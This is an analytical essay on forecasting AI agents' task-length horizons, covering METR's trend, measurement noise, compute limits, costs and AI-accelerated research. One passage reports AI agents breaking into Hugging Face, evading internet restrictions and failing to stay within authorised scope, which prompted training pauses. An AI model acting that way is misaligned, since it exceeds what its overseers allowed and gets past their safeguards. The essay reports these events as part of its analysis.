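Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, made a more careful comparison using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human plus a random part, since two tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. Moss then let the models' ability follow four paths over time. One gives exponential growth in the horizon, one gives faster growth, one allows growth that is faster or slower than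 exponential, and one levels off at a ceiling.

All four versions fitted the data about equally well, with nearly identical calibration. The exponential version had a doubling time of 4.3 months and reached one-month tasks in September 2028 on average. The two more flexible versions reached them in November 2027 and January 2028, and the version with a ceiling almost never reached them. The spread between the dates matters more than the dates, since the data ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

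Moss did find some evidence against growth that slows gradually without a ceiling, because the curve that could bend either way came out faster than exponential. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that including models from before 2023 would probably rule out some of the other curves too. Moss added those models and found that the four curves still fit about equally well, though none of the smooth curves fit the visible kink in the early data well.

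Forecasts depend heavily on the curve's shape, which nobody can yet measure. According to the METR note, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets, and changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Noise at the top of the chart

A bend would first appear among the newest models, which are also the ones METR measures least precisely. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its results provided little evidence to limit the upper end of its interval, which reached 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the noise was extreme.

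In March, METR (2026) published a study of how much the result depends on choices in the analysis. No task in the suite was then longer than 30 hours. The table shows how several defensible changes affect Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
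| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because it comes from giving the model better results than it had. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper and lowers the horizon.

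The result fell when METR left out public tasks, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, where Opus 4.5 never had. Developers could in principle have trained on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

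The correction for noise deals with errors in the human times. METR found that 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the longest times in the list are probably too long. METR simulated adding more noise, saw how the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. It treats the result as very rough and can't rule out any reduction in the horizons from 0% to 60%.

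Most of these changes lower the newest horizons and affect the older ones much less. The correction for noise, for example, made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore come from the measurement, and the same upward bias could hide the start of a real slowdown. METR's January note includes a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher. METR has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks, so if it has systematically misjudged their length, it has also misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

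In calendar time the problem is fairly small. A fall from 12 hours to 7.6 hours is about two-thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate. Even the lowest figure in the table puts Claude Opus 4.6 about five months behind its published value. This kind of error also doesn't undermine METR's long-run rate, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But a bend would have to show up over a year or so, and a shift of three to five months matters a great deal over that period.

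The curve could also bend because of how difficulty changes with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a small gain in ability over that range meant a large gain in horizon. Nobody knows whether there is a range among tasks that take people weeks where difficulty again barely rises, or one where it rises steeply. If it rises steeply, the horizon will grow more slowly when agents reach those tasks, even if they keep improving at the same rate.

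### Can one more task keep a model on the line?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on an online forum, is more sceptical. It argues that, if you assume a logistic curve, a new model is almost guaranteed to stay on the exponential trend by solving just one more task. METR also tends to add models that it expects to beat the previous best, and developers are training on work very similar to METR's tasks. The trend would then result from the method, and we could learn little about AI from it.

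The claim about single tasks has some merit. With the slope fitted earlier to Claude Opus 4.5, the predicted success rate near 50% falls by about 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so solving one more of them raised the success rate in that group by 7 points. If that group alone determined the horizon, solving one more task would raise the horizon by about 60%. The effect is smaller in practice because results on shorter tasks also help determine the horizon.

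A reply to the post points out that the logistic is one of many curves that fit the success rates reasonably well, and that others give the same exponential trend. METR's March study supports this, since reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is small next to growth of several hundredfold. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates a horizon, so the fitting doesn't force the horizons to grow at a steady rate.

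Because METR's curve is fitted to the logarithm of task length, a steady rise in the success rate appears as exponential growth in the horizon. But models still have to keep solving longer tasks at a steady pace, and METR didn't assume that they would. One new model landing on the line is weak evidence, since lucky results on a few tasks could put it there, but luck is a much harder way to explain the whole series.

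### Comparing agents with people's own reliability

People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different horizon: the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to that of METR's human testers. This horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's, and a faster-than-exponential curve fits its growth better than an exponential one.

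It is also extremely unstable. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon equal to more than 800,000 years. But the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks. Both success rates fall as tasks get longer, and when two curves are almost parallel, a small shift in either one moves the point where they cross very far.

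The proposal gives more weight to the date when agents match people on tasks of every length, which moved only from early to late 2026 under the tougher assumption. Still, the same kind of test results can show steady growth under one definition and explosive growth under another. METR's chart tracks the 50% horizon, so if it bends, other measures of the same agents might not.

### How late a bend would show

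Epidemiologists have tried for decades to predict when exponential growth will turn. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model that included lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The curve was already visibly bending, and the model fitted it well, yet it gave only a 26% chance that lockdown would bring cases to a peak. In the other 74% of outcomes, growth continued exponentially at a lower rate. Cases peaked around 18 April, possibly in part because of stricter measures that Spain introduced on 30 March.

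Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated data with no noise or gaps, and the growth phase was still consistent with a wide range of futures. Adding more days of data didn't always make their forecasts more certain.

The horizon could bend in the same ambiguous way. Suppose it starts at 40 hours, and its doubling time goes from four months to eight and stays there. After two years it would reach 320 hours, almost the same as the 350 hours it would reach on a curve with a ceiling of 400. After four years it would be above 2,500 hours on the slower exponential, but still just under 400 on the curve with the ceiling. A slowdown would therefore be good evidence about the following year, but it wouldn't show that agents were close to a limit.

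In some ways, forecasting progress in AI coding agents is harder than forecasting an epidemic. Epidemiologists know how a disease spreads and how many people it could infect, and they get new figures every day. METR gets a handful of frontier models to test each year. Even with daily counts, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened.

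The equations above give a rough estimate of how long it would take to detect a bend in coding agents' progress. If the ceiling is 10 times today's horizon, the gap between the logistic curve and a pure exponential is a factor of 1.2 after six months and 1.7 after a year. It reaches a factor of two, the usual size of METR's error bars in each direction, after about 14 months and a factor of four after about 20. By then growth has already slowed to less than half its original rate, so clear evidence of a bend will come only after the bend has happened.

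Detecting a bend even that early would require a suite with many tasks well above the current horizon and reliable data on how long they take people. METR's suites have typically had about four human attempts per task. At that rate, 50 tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four working years, and the hours would double each time the horizon does. According to Newsroom America, METR relied on estimates for the long tasks in its November update.

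A trend line fitted without data from long tasks can miss a bend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits a line to METR's time horizons but excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, because measurements in that range are unreliable. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the fit cannot show a slowdown that begins above 16 hours.

An easier approach is to compare successive models on the same long tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so the errors in their measurements partly cancel, and METR can rank two models more precisely than it can measure either one. If several new models in a row solved no more of the long tasks than their predecessors, even though people could still solve the rest, that would be fairly strong evidence of a slowdown. Fewer points on METR's chart would not be strong evidence because, as METR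 warns, its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models. By August, the page had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Forecasters can also use what they know about the cause of a turning point to estimate when it will come. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The estimates improved a great deal when forecasters fixed the turning point in advance, based on the sharp drop in mosquito numbers from May. For coding agents, the equivalent would be knowing when computing power, training data or money will run short.

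## The case that growth depends on inputs that may run short

Much of the progress in coding agents has come from higher spending. Developers have trained models with more computing power (compute) every year, used a growing share of it for reinforcement learning, and spent more on running agents for each task. If these budgets grow more slowly, the length of tasks that agents can complete should grow more slowly too. Forecasters can track these budgets more easily than they can estimate a ceiling from the shape of a curve, because chip orders and spending plans are partly public.

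### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this view into dates. They observed that the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates up to 2025. They then assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown in compute therefore does damage twice. With growth rates measured in logarithms, the result is

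future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, which keep to roughly the old pace until about 2028 and then slow. On that assumption, agents reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

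The forecast relies on strong assumptions. One is that research labour, human or artificial, is never the constraint, so AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. Another is that the horizon keeps following a power law in compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked the second assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share their algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although growth levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

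The dates already look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from the seven-month trend. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. Compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Up to 2025, the horizon and compute had grown at nearly the same rate. Either the ratio between them isn't constant, or some other input, most obviously reinforcement learning, has been growing much faster than total compute.

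### Reinforcement learning started from almost nothing

When OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost, so the company could increase it tenfold without raising the total much. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share, the same increase raises the total far more. The table shows the arithmetic, counting pretraining compute as 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
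|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times |

By the last row, compute for reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than total training compute. If the total grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute roughly tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart.

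Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition to compare the gains from different uses of compute. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's training curve for o3 fits this, rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

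Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody can pay for. He expected perhaps "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended. Agents would keep their gains, but the horizon might go back to doubling every seven months or so.

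Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the 10,000-fold figure comes from a handful of points on one company's charts. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was nearly free, and competition maths is a weak guide to debugging a large codebase.

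The best horizon grew about elevenfold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ord's argument allows for one or two last cheap jumps, so this growth doesn't refute it. Another year at the same pace, without a new method, would be much harder to reconcile with his argument. METR's finding at Anthropic that nothing seemed likely to slow progress much within 12 months is also evidence against an early end to the growth.

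### What an agent's work costs

Ord also worries that reinforcement learning helped largely by teaching models to use much longer reasoning, which costs money every time an agent runs. METR's chart doesn't show this cost. Its horizons roughly correspond to performance at the highest reasonable level of spending (METR, 2026).

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates agents' hourly costs from a METR chart of performance against spending. It divides the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the hours the task takes a person. At their cheapest points, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Agents cost far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon, the task length at which it fails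 half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence. He had few models to work with, and he suspected that METR's figures for the OpenAI models were several times too high.

Epoch AI objected that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly afterwards. Scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, took 43 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch's rough overall estimate is 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, an agent that is ten times too expensive becomes affordable within 12 to 17 months.

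A constant delay like this postpones growth in the length of affordable tasks but doesn't slow it. The affordable horizon grows more slowly than METR's only if new models keep getting less affordable at launch, which Ord thinks is happening.

Studies disagree widely on how fast AI model prices have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found rapid declines for models that offered the most performance for their price. Epoch AI reported an even faster decline in September 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower one.

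| Source | What it measures | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing tasks at a fixed level, since 2023 | About 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score, April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Zhu | Posted price per token of the same model, same period | 1.07 times |

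Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A team that always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job gets something like the fast decline, while a team that stays with one model sees almost none. Zhu's figures cover the whole market, including models that no one looking for the lowest price would choose.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which matters most for agents, and could not establish any decline. That result is weak because he had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months, and his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's figure. His per-token index did stop falling between January and July 2026, which is a reason not to assume fivefold declines will continue.

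New capabilities can become more expensive even as old ones become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on a set of graduate-level science questions. It explained much less of the progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, though they had only 21 data points for it. If the SWE-bench result holds for longer tasks, coding progress depends less on running costs than Ord fears.

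Coding teams can also pay far less than list prices. Zvi quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly Claude plan allows $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 use at list prices. A team that bases its budget on such a plan depends on the discount continuing as well as on the technology.

### How much is worth spending on an agent?

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares agents with people at equal budgets. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people only below that budget. This limit exists only because agents' returns currently diminish faster than people's.

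METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record.

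METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on a record from March 2026. It re-ran the apparent improvements more than 40 times. Those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a 1.5% improvement, while GPT-5.5 reached 1% and a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth merging, because some changes were brittle tricks tuned to the exact target.

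The dollar values depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR is more confident in using its method to compare models with each other than in the dollar values.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR expects that a more efficient set-up would lower costs without making the final improvement much larger. The agents mostly adjusted settings. So a lack of good ideas limited them more than a lack of money in this test, and falling token prices alone wouldn't have helped much. The rise from $0 for GPT-5 to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 must come largely from better models.

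This evidence comes from one problem, with one long run per model, and earlier agents had already made some of the easy gains. According to The Decoder's article on the new metric, METR didn't test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

### Chips, power and money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass $1 trillion a year around the start of 2029. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects combined capital spending of a little over $1 trillion for all the big cloud companies in 2027. A single developer therefore can't sustain fourfold growth for many more years.

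A frontier developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's total for a while if the developer takes a larger share. There is room for this because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. As with reinforcement learning's share of training, this growth has a limit, because a developer that already has most of the chips can expand its compute only as fast as chip production grows.

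Growth in chip production may be about to slow. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's capital spending at nearly $700 billion, so a trillion next year would be about 1.5 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of about 1.3 times a year for the improvement in chip performance per dollar. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that the compute companies buy each year would only double. That is well below the 3.4-fold annual growth in the world's capacity to run models that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found.

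Several inputs could cause trouble before then:

- **Money.** Epoch projected in June that the capital spending of five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, raise money or run down savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless argues, from Anthropic's case, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.
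- **Memory.** High-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. A memory shortage would therefore sharply reduce the number of chips a given budget buys.
- **Power.** A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. A trillion dollars would pay for about 26 of them, and grids would have to supply electricity on the scale of a large country's demand.

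Epoch estimates that token use is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as capacity, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. A shortage of capacity would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. AI developers would also have to choose more often between training the next model and serving customers with the current one.

### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

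Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms make a fixed level of performance about three times cheaper each year, after removing the effects of hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times for that estimate and notes that other measures are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum post, gets 16 to 60 times with one method, but its overall estimate is 20 times.

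Suppose the horizon follows a power law in the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. In the table, the horizon starts at 40 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 months | About 4,100 hours |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 5 months | About 1,100 hours |
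| Compute slows, and algorithms slow in proportion | 7.2 months | About 400 hours |

If algorithms improved twentyfold a year regardless of compute, the doubling time would lengthen only to about 4.3 months. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without using more and more compute for experiments. AI systems that do research could help them learn more from the same experiments.

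The published rates may also overstate how much algorithms help at the frontier, because they measure how fast known capabilities get cheaper. A developer can cut costs greatly by training a small model on a large model's output, but someone has to build the large model first.

### Pauses, shelved releases and the public trend

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September another agent got around internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised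 scope in internal tests.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for coordination on the pace of progress. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Zvi reports that Amodei has since published a second part with proposals for legislation, and that OpenAI has begun to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators.

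Frontier releases have still continued. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on its capability index. So OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven weeks of the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

Pauses of a few weeks are too short to see on METR's chart. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-week pause makes the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been. A pause would have to last 3.6 months to halve the horizon, a difference the usual size of METR's error bars. Even these estimates assume that all progress stops, but researchers can keep designing experiments and companies can keep installing chips while a training run is on hold.

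Delayed releases can have a larger effect on the public trend. METR's chart mostly tracks models that people can use, plotted by release date. A constant six-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it would shift the whole line without changing its slope. But if the delay grew from two months to eight over a year, public models would advance by only six months' worth of progress in that year. Their doubling time would appear to rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, even though progress inside the companies hadn't slowed. If the delay then shrank, public progress would appear to accelerate suddenly.

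High running costs can have the same effect, since a company may have a model that it can't afford to offer widely. People who build products on public models can reasonably plan around the public trend, but anyone who needs to know which models exist must get information from inside the companies. OpenAI has published a record of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and suggested perplexity as a metric for pacing development. It could help because a developer can calculate it before releasing a model, without having to find tasks long enough to challenge an agent.

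## The case that progress will speed up because AI does AI research

Money and chips may grow more slowly, but research labour could grow much faster. Coding agents already write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better agent can help its developer build the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they use the term for anything from a useful assistant to an AI that designs its successor without human involvement. If this feedback is strong enough, the length of the tasks that agents can complete will grow faster than any fixed doubling time implies.

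### When the loop sustains itself

Better agents add to research effort, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let capability mean how much research they get through in a day. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the agents now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

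2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times the previous one | 29 months | about 8 years |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times the previous one | 15 months | 23 months |

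With an r of 1.25, the formula gives infinite capability after 31 months. Capability can't actually become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point. But if r stayed at 1.25 for 23 months, capability would grow a thousandfold, compared with about twentyfold for an r of 0.8.

### How strong the loop looks today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the loop's strength from public data. Two of the nine economists who wrote it work at METR, and in a note for METR (2026) they say they want to know whether forecasters should expect progress to speed up.

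They estimate that doubling research inputs would about double the efficiency of algorithms, because both have roughly tripled annually in recent years. Doubling efficiency adds around 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point has to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

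The real gain per point has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when studies couldn't yet show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

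A loop below the threshold can still speed things up a great deal, because companies keep adding chips and staff anyway. Let x be the loop's strength as a fraction of the threshold. In this model, the index eventually rises at

1 / (1 − x)

times the rate it would have without the loop. At 9% per point, x is about 0.56 and progress settles at 2.3 times the old pace. So a company could double its pace and still be well short of a self-sustaining loop, in which case progress would slow again if it stopped adding chips and staff.

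In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is measuring the same quantity, his estimate implies that x is between 0.1 and 0.2 and that AI speeds up progress by at most 25%. METR's later findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with such a weak loop, though Naam did say that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

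The loop's strength can also change. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and agents can improve only one. If they make it ten times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by 45%. If they improve it until it needs no compute, the total falls by 50%, and then progress stalls until agents learn to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

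### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi reports that METR received data including records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

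On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR itself allows for a wider range of 1.3 to 3, and its estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a pace about twice as fast.

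The result partly depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a technical report published with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer unreleased models. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. METR's public time horizons don't show a recent speed-up either.

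METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts any of them could have kept it going this long. The timing also fits, because the pace picked up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher at Anthropic said promising new directions had come about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

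However, METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. For AI to cause most of the acceleration now, its contribution must have grown while the contribution from those other causes shrank. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what Anthropic removed: estimates of how much training had sped up, a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and analysis of several bottlenecks. The public therefore has to take METR's word for the 80% figure and for its tentative finding that no serious bottleneck is likely within 12 months.

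Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued, plausibly, that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its judgement deserves considerable weight, but less than published data would.

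Staff surveys reported the largest gains, but they are the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. Someone who works 12 times faster on half of a job, and no faster on the other half, finishes the job 1.8 times faster. A 12-fold gain on some tasks is therefore compatible with a twofold gain for the company.

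In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The latest answers are double those that staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. That increase may be more informative than the level, but staff may also report larger gains because they expect each new model to be better.

### Other explanations for a doubling

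Some critics think the acceleration has more to do with spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics objected that the public evidence lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

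Compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up, because multiplying training compute by the same factor every year adds roughly the same number of index points every year. METR ruled that out for training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments and for running agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic has done something similar, much of AI's contribution comes from buying more AI labour. METR would still be right that AI caused the speed-up, but part of the speed-up would fade when that spending levelled off.

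Revenue growth could sustain the spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

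Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's alternative reading of Anthropic's scores the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually give a one-time jump in capability. Allowing for that jump, the pace since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the earlier one, which is within METR's own range of 1.3 to 3. But if Mythos had been only a jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimated acceleration, and instead it rose from 1.7 to 1.9. This is some evidence against a pure jump, though it rests on a few months of models.

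Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a fair answer to Ord, but it can't settle the matter for anyone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

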